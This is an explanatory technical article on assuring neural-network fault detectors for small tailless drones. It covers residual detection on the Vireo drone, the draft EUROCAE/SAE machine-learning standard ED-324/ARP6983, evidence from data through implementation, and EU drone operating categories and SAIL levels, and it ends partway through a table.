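# Certifying the stability of neural-network fault detectors for small unmanned aircraft under EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34 standards

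## Neural fault detectors and how aviation assures equipment

A fault detector is an onboard function that reads an aircraft's sensor and command signals and reports whether a component has failed. Engineers have long built these functions from equations of motion. A neural fault detector instead uses a neural network, a function whose internal numbers come from training on recorded or simulated flights. Before an aviation authority lets an aircraft rely on a detector, the applicant (the company seeking approval) has to show that it works as intended. For a neural network, part of that work is assessing stability, meaning whether small errors in the inputs can change the detector's result. Stability here is a property of the trained model, not of the aircraft's flight.

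### From signals to alarm

Most fault detectors take in signals, usually sensor measurements and autopilot commands, and turn them into a number that stays small in healthy flight and grows when something has broken. In a conventional design, this number is a residual, the difference between a measured quantity and a model's prediction of it, while in a neural design it is a score that the network computes. When the number crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which triggers a response.

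Venkataraman, Bauer and colleagues, in *Comparison of Fault Detection and Isolation Methods for a Small Unmanned Aircraft*, worked through a simple case on the Vireo, a 1.28 kg drone with a 0.97 m wingspan that the University of Minnesota flies. The Vireo has no tail. It steers with two elevons, control surfaces on the trailing edge of the wing that do the work of both elevator and aileron: moved together they pitch the aircraft, moved in opposite directions they roll it. The simplest of the three methods in the paper feeds the roll command into a linear model of the aircraft, which gives a predicted roll rate $\hat p$, and subtracts the roll rate $p$ that the gyro measured:

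$$e = \hat p - p$$

A filter smooths the residual $e$, and the method declares a fault when $|e|$ reaches 12.5 degrees per second. If an elevon sticks, the aircraft no longer rolls as commanded, and the residual grows.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as a gust reported as a fault, but increases missed detections of real failures. Venkataraman and colleagues chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on recordings of healthy flights. They then ran the methods on recordings of two flights in which the right elevon was deliberately made to stick at eleven points, by five to seven degrees. The simple method caught ten of the eleven faults, taking 2.2 to 12.9 seconds. A slower method, which runs three models side by side (healthy, left elevon stuck, right elevon stuck) and picks the one that fits best, caught all eleven but took up to 14.7 seconds.

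Those delays matter because the aircraft drifts away from steady flight while the fault goes unreported. The Minnesota group estimated from simulations that the longest tolerable delay was nine seconds for an elevon stuck within one degree of its trim position, the setting that holds level flight. A surface stuck further from trim would presumably leave less time. Faults took longer to detect in straight and level flight than in banked turns. This makes sense because the autopilot commands almost no movement in level flight, so a stuck surface behaves much like a working one. A good autopilot also makes faults harder to detect because it corrects for their effects.

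Depending on the aircraft, a remote pilot may take over after the alarm, or a parachute may open. A more ambitious option is to keep flying. In *Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Using One Aerodynamic Control Surface*, Venkataraman and Seiler switched the Vireo to a backup controller that used the throttle to manage speed and height and the one working elevon to steer, and flew it through the final approach to a landing. The backup controller needs information about which elevon has failed, so the detector must isolate the fault as well as detect it. No detector ran in these flights; the researchers supplied the fault information directly to the controller. The tests are evidence that the response works when that information is correct and on time, but they don't show how well it would work with a real detector.

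### Why small drones rely on it

Airliners guard against actuator failure mainly by carrying extra actuators. According to Venkataraman and Seiler's *Safe Flight Using One Aerodynamic Control Surface*, the Boeing 777 has two actuators on each elevator and outboard aileron, three on its single rudder, and fourteen spoilers with one actuator each. Manufacturers use this approach, called hardware redundancy, to meet the requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

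A small drone has neither the weight allowance nor the budget for redundant hardware. On a two-elevon aircraft without fault-tolerant control, a failure of either elevon can bring the aircraft down. The same paper reports a theoretical estimate of $2.2 \times 10^{-2}$ failures per flight hour, or about one every 45 hours, for another Minnesota research drone built from off-the-shelf parts, although the group had not lost that aircraft. On the Vireo, three of the small electric servomotors that move the elevons failed in 35 flights.

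The alternative to duplicate hardware is analytical redundancy, in which software infers the failure from signals already on board. The aircraft already has gyros for stabilisation and already generates commands, so comparing the two requires only computation. Ducard (2014), in *Actuator Fault Detection in UAVs*, requires that fault tolerance on small, cheap drones not add significantly to the number of actuators or sensors. Baskaya, Bronz and Delahaye, in *Flight Simulation of a MAKO UAV for Use in Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, acknowledge that the approach may be less effective and less simple than duplicate hardware.

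A designer could instead fit a position sensor to each control surface. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a similar setup, in which a diagnosis module compares commanded positions with positions read from encoders. This is the better starting point for aircraft that have encoders. The Vireo has none, and an encoder on the servo shaft would not detect a linkage that had come off the surface.

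Inferring the fault from the aircraft's motion is harder than it sounds. Baskaya and colleagues describe actuator faults with one line of algebra,

$$u = E\,u_c + u_f$$

in which $u_c$ is what the autopilot commands, $u$ is what the surfaces do, $E$ holds an effectiveness between 0 and 1 for each actuator, and $u_f$ is an added offset. A weakened surface has an effectiveness of, say, 0.5 and no offset. A stuck surface has an effectiveness of zero and an offset equal to the angle at which it stuck. The same formula covers a surface that has run to its limit and one that floats loosely around trim. In their simulation, healthy and faulty flights separated well enough that a simple linear classifier looked sufficient. Their real accelerometer readings, from a flight with one surface at half effectiveness, were another matter: the healthy and faulty points lay on top of each other, and the paper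 concedes that telling them apart from that plot seems impossible. Anyone judging a detector that has only seen simulated data should keep that pair of plots in mind.

### A running example, and what is inside its network

The example throughout is an invented tailless drone of about 1.5 kg, with two elevons, one propeller and no sensors on the control surfaces. An onboard neural network receives eight signals: three rotation rates from the gyros, three accelerations from the accelerometers, and the two elevon commands. It processes the last half second of flight at 50 readings a second, so its input is 25 readings of eight signals, or 200 numbers. It outputs two scores between 0 and 1, one for each elevon. A score above the threshold flags that elevon as stuck or weakened, and the autopilot switches to a backup controller and heads for a landing site.

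The network is a feedforward network, the plainest kind, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction and nothing carries over from one verdict to the next. Each layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $W$ is a grid of numbers called weights, $b$ is a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Without $\sigma$ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula. The example network has two inner layers, with 32 and 16 outputs, and then a final layer for the two scores, whose $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That comes to 6,944 weights and 50 offsets, which is tiny by the standards of machine learning.

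A training program sets those numbers. Developers collect stretches of flight, each labeled healthy, left elevon faulty, or right elevon faulty, and start from random weights. The program measures how far the scores are from the labels, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. After many thousands of these steps, the error on the training flights is small. The developers then freeze the weights, so the drone flies with a fixed function that always computes the same output for the same input. It remains uncertain how that function behaves on inputs that were not in the training flights.

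Neural detectors are attractive because they don't require an accurate model of the aircraft, which for a cheap drone may cost more than the project can afford. In *Neural Network-based Fault Detection and Identification for Quadrotors using Dynamic Symmetry*, Garg and Fan (2023) trained a recurrent network, which does keep a memory between readings, to detect faults in a four-rotor drone using only measured outputs and commands. In simulation it identified partial and complete motor faults with over 90 per cent accuracy, about as well as a model-based detector. That is a good research result but falls far short of what flight requires, since the example drone would produce 50 verdicts a second. Research on model-based methods also continues. *Aircraft System Identification Approach for Control Surface Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, evaluates five real-time estimation methods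 for detecting weakened control surfaces on a small fixed-wing aircraft. An applicant who chooses a network should expect to be asked why a simpler method would not do.

### Regulations, means of compliance and standards

Three kinds of document govern aircraft equipment. A regulation is law, and it states a result that the applicant must achieve, in terms general enough to cover equipment of any design. A means of compliance is a method that the authority has said it will accept for demonstrating that result. An industry standard is a text that engineers from companies, laboratories and authorities have agreed on in committee, and it has no legal force of its own.

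*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows how the layers fit together. It explains how to comply with one regulation on the safety of systems in transport aeroplanes. It offers "acceptable means, but not the only means", states that it lacks the force of law, and lets applicants propose alternatives. Small drones fall under different rules, but the division of labour is the same. For software, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises an industry standard in the same way. This route is also voluntary, but an applicant who chooses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*,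 harmonised with the American one as far as practicable.

Two of the bodies that write such standards matter most here. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, develops them in Europe. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, develops them in the United States for aerospace as well as road vehicles. EUROCAE often publishes jointly with SAE or with RTCA, another American body, which is why most of these documents carry two numbers. Three of them carry the weight of an ordinary project:

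- ARP4754B/ED-79B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how requirements pass down from the aircraft to each piece of equipment.
- DO-178C/ED-12C covers airborne software.
- DO-254/ED-80 covers airborne electronic hardware.

The amount of assurance work required depends on how much harm an error could do. Engineers first ask how a function's failure or misbehaviour would affect the aircraft and people, and place the effect in one of five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. In the simplest case, these classes correspond to assurance levels A to E, in that order. A design error is present in every copy of the product from the first day and can cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Because it doesn't develop at random like wear in a bearing, engineers grade the rigour of the development work instead of calculating a failure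 rate. The level also depends on how the function is used. An error in the example network would matter little if the network only wrote entries in a maintenance log. If the autopilot acts on the network's output, a false alarm can abort a healthy flight and a missed detection can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the software guidance as consisting of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. Traceability connects this evidence. Developers break each system requirement into software requirements, write code for those, and record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can find the code that fulfils any requirement and the reason any line of code exists. Tests come from the requirements. At levels A to C, the developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the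 tests have executed. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

### Where a neural network does not fit

EUROCAE set up WG-114, a working group on artificial intelligence, in June 2019 to work jointly with SAE's committee G-34. The joint group had more than 500 engineers and researchers, with the FAA and EASA represented (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, *EUROCAE WG114*, 2021). EUROCAE's page on the group's remit, *Artificial Intelligence*, allowed six months for the first task, identifying the problems with existing standards, but the work took nearly two years. The resulting 61-page statement of concerns was published both as SAE International's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and as EUROCAE's ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021).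 EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, summarises the concerns. They arise because a network's behaviour comes from data. For the Minnesota residual, an engineer can specify the steps: predict the roll rate, subtract, filter, and compare with 12.5 degrees per second. For the example network, the engineer can specify that it shall flag a stuck elevon, how often and how fast, but no requirement describes the detailed behaviour encoded in its 6,944 weights. That behaviour came from the training flights. The quality of those flights therefore affects safety, and a gap in them, such as a lack of banked turns in gusty wind, can cause a fault in the product that no code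 review would find.

Traceability then fails in both directions. A reviewer cannot pick one weight in the example network and identify the requirement it implements, because no weight has a separate function. Conventional engineering can also involve fitting values to data. The Minnesota group set its thresholds from flight data and tuned some of its noise settings by trial and error. But there were only a handful of these numbers, each with a physical meaning and a unit, so a reviewer could question every one.

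Structural coverage is also a weak measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through practically all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. For the example network, that figure means only that the network has been run once, whereas for ordinary software it would mean that the tests had visited every branch the programmer wrote.

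How much of this an applicant faces depends on the software level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) accepts that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, but notes that level D does not include the objectives for low-level requirements, the detailed ones from which programmers write code. If the developer treats the network as replacing only those requirements, the traceability problem has no effect at level D. This reading of the standard is legitimate, but it does not make the network easier to understand or help an applicant whose detector is assigned level C or above.

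*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that the regulations can stay as they are if all learning ends before the aircraft flies, but reports that the standards give too little guidance for a complete demonstration. The joint committee also concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own and need a supplement. Gabreau and colleagues listed challenges for that supplement, including detecting unexpected behaviour in a network and assessing, by proof or by experiment, how well a trained model tolerates disturbed inputs. The committee has since been drafting the supplement as a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983.

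## What the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers and what evidence it expects

ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's public page for the working group, *WG-114*, listed a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published and an authority recognises it, an applicant can use the draft to prepare for a reviewer's likely questions but cannot claim compliance with it.

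The expected publication date has moved several times. In 2021, two years after the joint committee formed, Gabreau and colleagues expected a first issue by mid-2023. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025. SAE's first ballot on the text closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comment on that draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. The standard was not published by the end of June, so a project that needs approval in 2027 should not depend on publication in December.

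The title has changed too, which matters to anyone searching for the document. In the consultation notice, the title described a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products implementing AI. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) kept that title and presented the document as the first international standard of its kind. The title on the group's page is now "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning", which narrows AI to machine learning and refers to assurance instead of certification.

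The draft text is not freely available, and the public accounts describe different stages of it. Gabreau and colleagues outlined an early version of the development process in 2021. *CertifAI* (2023) and the 2024 paper on object detection show later stages. *CertifAI* is a set of slides from ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse whose researchers contributed to the implementation section. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes Draft 7 and warns that the content may change. Two industry papers from about the same time give no draft number: one by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

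The committee has published one document besides its statement of concerns, a taxonomy numbered ER-027 by EUROCAE and AIR6987 by SAE. SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) is 25 pages long and sorts AI techniques into classes. Its stated scope excludes guidance, objectives and safety considerations. An applicant can cite it only to establish that the example detector uses supervised learning.

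### What the first issue covers

Issue 1, as Draft 7 defines it, applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic management. It covers models that are trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the correct answer, and that do not change once in use. The example detector meets both conditions because it is trained on labelled flights and its weights are frozen.

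An adaptive fault detector, which keeps adjusting its weights in flight to suit a particular airframe, would be outside the standard's scope. A detector that learns only what healthy flight looks like, and raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar, also appears to fall outside because it uses no fault labels. Developers often favour this second design because recordings of real faults are scarce, so a team should establish whether the standard covers it before collecting data.

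The draft also applies only up to assurance level C, or up to AL 3 and SWAL 2 on the two corresponding scales for ground systems. The applicant still has to determine the level through a functional hazard assessment, the analysis that assigns the severity classes. If the assessment for the example drone classed a missed detection as hazardous and assigned the detector level B, the team could not use the draft, however good the network was. They would have to redesign the system to depend less on the detector, or agree on another method with the authority.

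Issue 1 does not cover information security or human factors. An applicant must still prevent someone from replacing the weights file and show that a remote pilot can understand the alarm, but will need guidance from elsewhere to do both. EUROCAE plans separate reports on the two subjects for the end of 2026. Supporting information for the standard, a set of use cases and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, have a target date of 30 June 2027. If both dates hold, the first applicants will work from the objectives for six months without the committee's worked examples.

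### The ML constituent

The existing standards divide an aircraft into systems and the software and hardware items inside them. Between systems and items, the draft adds a unit called the ML constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The applicant assures the constituent as a single entity. Conventional system development stops at its boundary, where the machine-learning process begins. The ANITI slides place this process below ARP4754 and above DO-178C and DO-254. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the extra layer with the one that an existing standard, ED-124/DO-297, adds for computers that several aircraft functions share.

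Draft 7 has two categories of constituent. A category 1 constituent contains whole items. For example, the constituent in a camera-based landing aid might contain one software item to prepare the images, a special processor to run the network, and another software item to interpret the result. A category 2 constituent is part of a single item, in which the model and its data processing share a program or a chip with conventional functions.

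The example detector has 6,944 weights, so the obvious choice is to compile it into the autopilot's software, which puts it in category 2. It would be in category 1 if its developers instead put it on its own circuit board, with separate items for software and hardware.

In either case the team has to decide where to draw the boundary. In the example, it should enclose the code that collects 25 readings, the code that scales each signal, the network itself, and the comparison of the two scores with the threshold. The logic that switches to the backup controller stays outside as ordinary software. The scaling code belongs inside because if it divided the roll rate by the wrong constant, the detector would give wrong results even though the network was exactly as its developers verified it.

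### Why a frozen network is deterministic

An ordinary frozen network is deterministic. Replaying the same half second of flight on the same flight computer always gives the same two scores. EUROCAE's description of the group's remit is therefore wrong about such a network when it makes the common claim that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of learned models as "neither random nor unpredictable".

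Three facts probably contribute to the confusion. First, training usually involves chance, so two runs that start from different random weights produce different networks, although each network is a fixed function once trained. Second, because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum, so a laptop and a flight computer may give slightly different scores. Some parallel processors vary the order from run to run, and a designer who uses one has to control for that. Third, engineers describe performance with statistics. A detection rate of 95 per cent means that the network catches 95 of every 100 faults in some collection of flights, not that it catches a particular fault on some attempts and misses it on others.

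Given this distinction, rerunning a test that the detector has passed adds almost no evidence, because the result is bound to be the same. The uncertainty is about inputs that nobody has tested, including those that differ from a tested input only by a little sensor noise.

### The W-shaped process and its evidence

Engineers often draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through tests of each design level against its requirements. The draft joins two of these Vs into a W. In the first V, the team specifies, trains and verifies the model on development computers. In the second, it turns the model into flight software or hardware and verifies the result on the aircraft's own equipment. Gabreau and colleagues noted in 2021 that the life cycle does not require the work to follow a particular order. A team can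 go back and collect data from more flights after a poor test result, as long as the final evidence is complete and consistent.

Draft 7's tables of objectives are not public, so this list combines the 2021 life cycle with later accounts by Bezzecchi, Valot and their colleagues. The published standard may divide or name the evidence differently.

| Step | Evidence a reviewer would expect |
|---|---|
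| Requirements | Assurance plans; constituent requirements with links to system requirements and the hazard assessment; reasons for any requirement without such a link; review records |
| Operational design domain | Each operating parameter with its range; combinations that matter; links to the aircraft's own operating limits |
| Data | Data requirements; origin of each recording; labelling rules; separate training, validation and test sets; quality checks; description of the signal processing |
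| Model design and training | Chosen architecture and the reasons for it; training settings; tool versions; training records; the frozen model under version control |
| Model verification | Results against every model requirement; stability and robustness results; analysis of each failure |
| Implementation | Unambiguous model description; software or hardware requirements; comparison of the flight version with the trained model; the usual DO-178C or DO-254 evidence |
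| Integration | Test results on the target equipment and in the aircraft; list of known problems; complete links from system requirements to results |

### From requirements to a verified model

**Requirements.** The team derives requirements for the data and the model from what the system needs. For the example drone, the system requirement might be that the backup controller takes over early enough to save the aircraft. The constituent requirements would state how soon and in what share of cases the detector must flag a stuck elevon, and how many false alarms per flight hour are tolerable. Other requirements come from the team's design choices. For example, no system requirement calls for 50 readings a second, but once the designers choose that rate, the detector depends on it, and the safety engineers need to know.

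Gabreau and colleagues pointed out that training data contains part of a learned model's specification. If the data were the whole specification, there would be no basis for judging a dataset to be bad, so the system needs a specification that is independent of the data. A requirement such as "95 per cent accuracy on the test set" is not independent, because its meaning depends entirely on which flights are in the test set. A set full of steep turns would make the requirement easy to meet.

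**Operational design domain.** The team next lists the conditions in which the model has to work. Sources use different terms for these conditions. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that SAE and ISO road-vehicle standards use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, while EASA calls that the "operational domain" and reserves the longer term for the part containing the model. According to the 2024 object-detection paper, the draft starts with a domain for the system and derives the constituent's domain from it. An applicant can avoid confusion by always stating whether a domain belongs to the system or the constituent.

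The constituent's domain may be wider than the system's. If the example drone is allowed to fly in winds up to 10 metres per second, the team might train and test the detector in winds up to 12, so that the strongest permitted wind is not at the edge of the data. The domain for an elevon detector would also include airspeed, bank angle, turbulence, mass, balance, battery voltage and the angle at which an elevon sticks.

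This step usually fails because the list omits something. Suppose it leaves out mass, and an operator fits a heavier camera. The drone now rolls more slowly than it did in any training flight, much as it would with a weakened elevon, so the detector raises false alarms. Every later test can still pass because it uses the same incomplete list. The MLEAP research project, which EASA commissioned, found such omissions hard to rule out because judging whether a domain is complete requires knowing the full extent of the phenomena in it.

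The developers divide their recordings into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between designs. This use of "validation" is unrelated to the usual aviation sense, which is checking that requirements are right. The developers use the test set to measure the finished model, and should not use it to build or tune anything.

Randomly assigning the example detector's inputs to the training and test sets would break that separation. Two successive inputs share 24 of their 25 readings, so the test set would contain near-copies of the training data. The test results would be excellent but nearly worthless as evidence of how the detector performs on new flights. Each flight therefore has to go entirely into one set, and a reviewer should ask for the list of flights in each.

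The description of the signal processing deserves the same attention. Gabreau and colleagues noted that the processing in flight may differ from the processing that prepared the training data, because in flight it works on a live stream rather than stored files. For example, a developer smoothing a stored recording can use the readings that come after each point, which the drone doesn't have yet. If nobody notices the difference, the network learns from cleaner signals than it will receive in flight.

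**Design and training.** The developers choose the number and size of the layers and settings such as how far each training step moves the weights, then train the network. Individual weights can't be traced to requirements, so the developers have to trace requirements through the process. For any model, the records should connect a requirement to the data that represents it, the exact version of the dataset, the training run, the frozen weights and the test results.

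Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training tools and to base their case mainly on the frozen model. That is sensible for a small network, which a team can test far more thoroughly than it can examine a large training library. Training records still matter after an accident, because investigators who want to know why the detector missed a fault can't reproduce the model that was flying if someone has edited the dataset without keeping the old version. A mistake that leaves fewer traces is to train forty networks and keep the one that scores best on the test set. This makes the test set part of the tuning, so the winning score is too optimistic.

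**Model verification.** At the end of the first V, the team checks the frozen model against its requirements. Valot and colleagues list the relevant properties as stability, generalisation (working on data that was not in the training set), performance and robustness. Gabreau and colleagues expected the checks to use either formal methods, which prove a property mathematically, or statistical procedures. Verification also covers the datasets and the description of the signal processing, since an error in either can invalidate a good result.

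A good overall score can hide a failed step. A detector might catch 96 per cent of stuck elevons overall but only half of those that stick near the trim position in level flight, where the Minnesota group also found faults slow to show. Or it might score well on every recorded flight but change its result when a gyro reading shifts by less than the sensor's normal error. In either case the team can collect more data, retrain the detector, narrow the domain, or add protection elsewhere in the system. The ANITI slides place "mitigation means" beside model verification for this purpose. The team can lower the pass mark after seeing the result only if the safety engineers can justify the new figure from the system's needs.

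### From the trained model to the aircraft

A model is trained in a program on a powerful computer, and the flight computer needs its own version. The draft connects the two with a model description, a fixed document or file that defines the network without the training program. Valot and colleagues draw two objectives from the draft. The description must unambiguously define every operation and how the operations combine. The flight version must preserve the description's meaning, so that the properties verified in the first V still hold.

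The paper distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a neural network. The first gives only the mathematics, such as $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$. The second adds the number format, for instance 32-bit decimals or 8-bit integers, and what happens when a value is too large for it. The third adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth assigns each operation to particular hardware. A copy that matches at the fourth level gives outputs identical to the last bit, but making one can require reconstructing the inner workings of a training program that changes every few months.

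Valot and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which allows small differences and budgets for them. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$, $\hat f_1(x)$ the trained model's output and $\hat f_2(x)$ the output on the flight computer. Then

$$|f(x)-\hat f_2(x)| \le |f(x)-\hat f_1(x)| + |\hat f_1(x)-\hat f_2(x)|$$

The flight version's error is at most the trained model's error plus any error the conversion adds. If the requirement allows a maximum error $R$ and the trained model's largest error is $E$, the conversion may add at most $R - E$. The team works out a similar allowance for each performance measure and applies the smallest. The engineers who build the flight version then only have to compare it with the trained model, and don't need the correct answers.

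The group tried this on two helicopter networks. One estimates structural loads and has the same three-layer form as the example detector. The smallest difference allowed between its outputs and the trained model's was 0.015. On a PowerPC processor designed for embedded use, the outputs differed by at most 0.0000007, far below the limit. A version using 16-bit integers differed by 0.002 and passed, and a 12-bit version differed by 0.03 and failed. The paper also marks a 14-bit version as a failure, although the largest difference it lists is 0.01, which is below the limit. Rounding in the table may be the cause, but a reviewer would have to query the discrepancy in a certification file.

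For a detector, what matters is how many verdicts change. With a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 0.002 can change a verdict only when the trained model's score lies between 0.498 and 0.502, and the team can count how many test scores fall in that range. The method has two gaps relevant to stability. Valot and colleagues compared outputs only on the test inputs, which they acknowledge may not be enough to check an implementation. Their paper also lists stability among the properties to preserve, but its experiments measure only accuracy. An applicant who has calculated the trained model's safety margin against sensor noise would have to subtract the conversion error from that margin before claiming it for the drone.

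The rest of the implementation follows the existing standards. Developers write or generate code from the model description, trace it, test it and show that it finishes in time. The example network needs about 350,000 multiplications a second, so timing is unlikely to be a problem even on a cheap processor. Hand edits are more likely to cause trouble. Valot and colleagues always had to alter the exported model description before their code generators would accept it. Such a change may be harmless, but if nobody reviews it, the team will be flying a different network from the one it verified.

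Integration is the last stage of the W. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers have to assess the flight version's fidelity with the constituent running in its full system or software, because they cannot establish it by examining items one at a time. Suppose a detector passed every bench test at 50 readings a second, but the busy processor on the aircraft delivers only 40. The 25 readings now span 0.625 seconds instead of 0.5, so every manoeuvre appears faster in the network's input than it is, and the error rates measured earlier no longer apply. A swapped sign on one gyro axis, or inputs in degrees instead of radians, would do similar damage. Bench tests with stored inputs would not detect any of these faults.

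Draft 7 treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. Correct software is acceptable, possibly with a list of known problems, and incorrect software is not. The draft treats sensors, memory and processors as ordinary hardware, which can fail at random. A gyro failure is therefore not an error in the model, but the system's designers have to decide what the detector should do when a gyro fails.

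### Reasons for the narrow scope, and objections

In its presentation, the committee defends the limits of issue 1 as protection against the risks of a new technology. Excluding learning in service removes the risk that a model drifts away from what the applicant verified, and the level C ceiling keeps unforeseen errors out of the functions where they would do the most harm. Up to that ceiling, the objectives become stricter as the severity of the effects increases. The draft also leaves the established system standards unchanged and fills only the gap between them. Bezzecchi and colleagues also attribute the ceiling to a lack of agreement among the members, who include the authorities, on guidance for levels A and B. Aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted techniques for assuring it at those levels.

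A small network with 200 inputs is much easier to analyse than the large vision models that most committee members presumably had in mind, and it arguably deserves a higher ceiling. The draft does not distinguish between the two, which is a real drawback for developers of simple detectors, though defensible in a first issue.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different objection, that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them. These include expected error, confidence level, data completeness, and sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection has some force, since a team could follow every planned step and still produce a detector that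 is too sensitive to gyro noise. But the draft does include verification of the model and its implementation, so the dispute is about emphasis. An applicant can satisfy both sides by setting a numerical limit on sensitivity at the requirements step and then measuring sensitivity on the flight computer.

EASA's main worry has been timing, because it wants the standard to support its own rulemaking on AI. The standard was still unpublished in September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward domain-specific requirements. EASA's guidance is also becoming broader than the standard. The proposed third issue of its AI concept paper covers reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for issue 2 of the standard.

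*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* reports criticism from outside the committee that engineers can verify some of EASA's learning-assurance objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. The criticism concerns EASA's process, but some of it probably applies to the draft too, because the committee had mapped EASA's objectives to the draft's by the time of SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024). Valot and colleagues note that the draft's objectives are deliberately open to interpretation so that companies can keep their own methods. This helps companies that have an established process and a long relationship with their certification authority. Before training the final network, a small drone maker with neither should get the reviewer's agreement on what evidence will be sufficient.

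## Choosing the approval route and assurance level for a small drone

Many small drones fly legally even though no one outside the manufacturer has examined their software. European and US rules classify drones mainly by where and how they fly, and only the riskier operations involve a reviewer who might ask for learning-assurance evidence. An applicant therefore has to settle the approval route before the assurance level. Both depend partly on where the drone flies, because a crash over a town is more likely to kill someone than one over farmland.

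### The European categories

EU law divides drone operations into three categories. The open category requires no authorisation and covers drones under 25 kg that stay within the remote pilot's sight and generally below 120 metres. A class label shows that the drone meets product requirements, such as those on mass, speed and noise, but those requirements set no assurance level for a fault detector. If the example drone flies only in the open category, nobody will examine its neural network.

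The certified category covers the riskiest drone operations, such as carrying passengers. It is regulated much like crewed aviation, and the drone needs a type certificate, which is the aviation authority's approval of its design. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2024) proposed airworthiness rules for such drones.

The specific category covers operations between the open and certified categories, including many inspection and delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight. The operator has to assess the risk, usually with SORA (specific operations risk assessment), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) contains the European text of the current version, 2.5. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) recommended that national authorities accept applications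 under the previous version for only six more months, so a new application in late 2026 should use version 2.5.

The operator estimates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the air risk from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. Protective measures such as a parachute can lower the ground risk. Together, the ground and air risks give a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level) from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operation needs. A SAIL applies to a whole operation and is separate from the assurance levels A to E.

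The method centres on loss of control of the operation, a state in which the outcome depends largely on luck or which no contingency procedure could handle. A crash counts, and so does an unplanned parachute descent. The risk to people is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{fatality}) = P(\text{loss of control}) \times P(\text{fatality} \mid \text{loss of control})$$

EASA's proposed *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#05/10/12* (2023) assumed that one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone at SAIL III. It allowed $5 \times 10^{-4}$ technical losses of control per flight hour and assumed that technical failures cause half of all losses. The total is therefore $10^{-3}$ losses per flight hour, or one fatality per million flight hours. For SAIL IV, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) uses one fatality in 100 losses of control and allows about $10^{-4}$ losses per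 flight hour. This keeps the tolerated risk to people the same by requiring the drone to be more reliable where a crash is more likely to kill someone.

| SAIL | Who reviews the design | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | The national authority, which for flights within sight may check only a compliance matrix | None for system safety |
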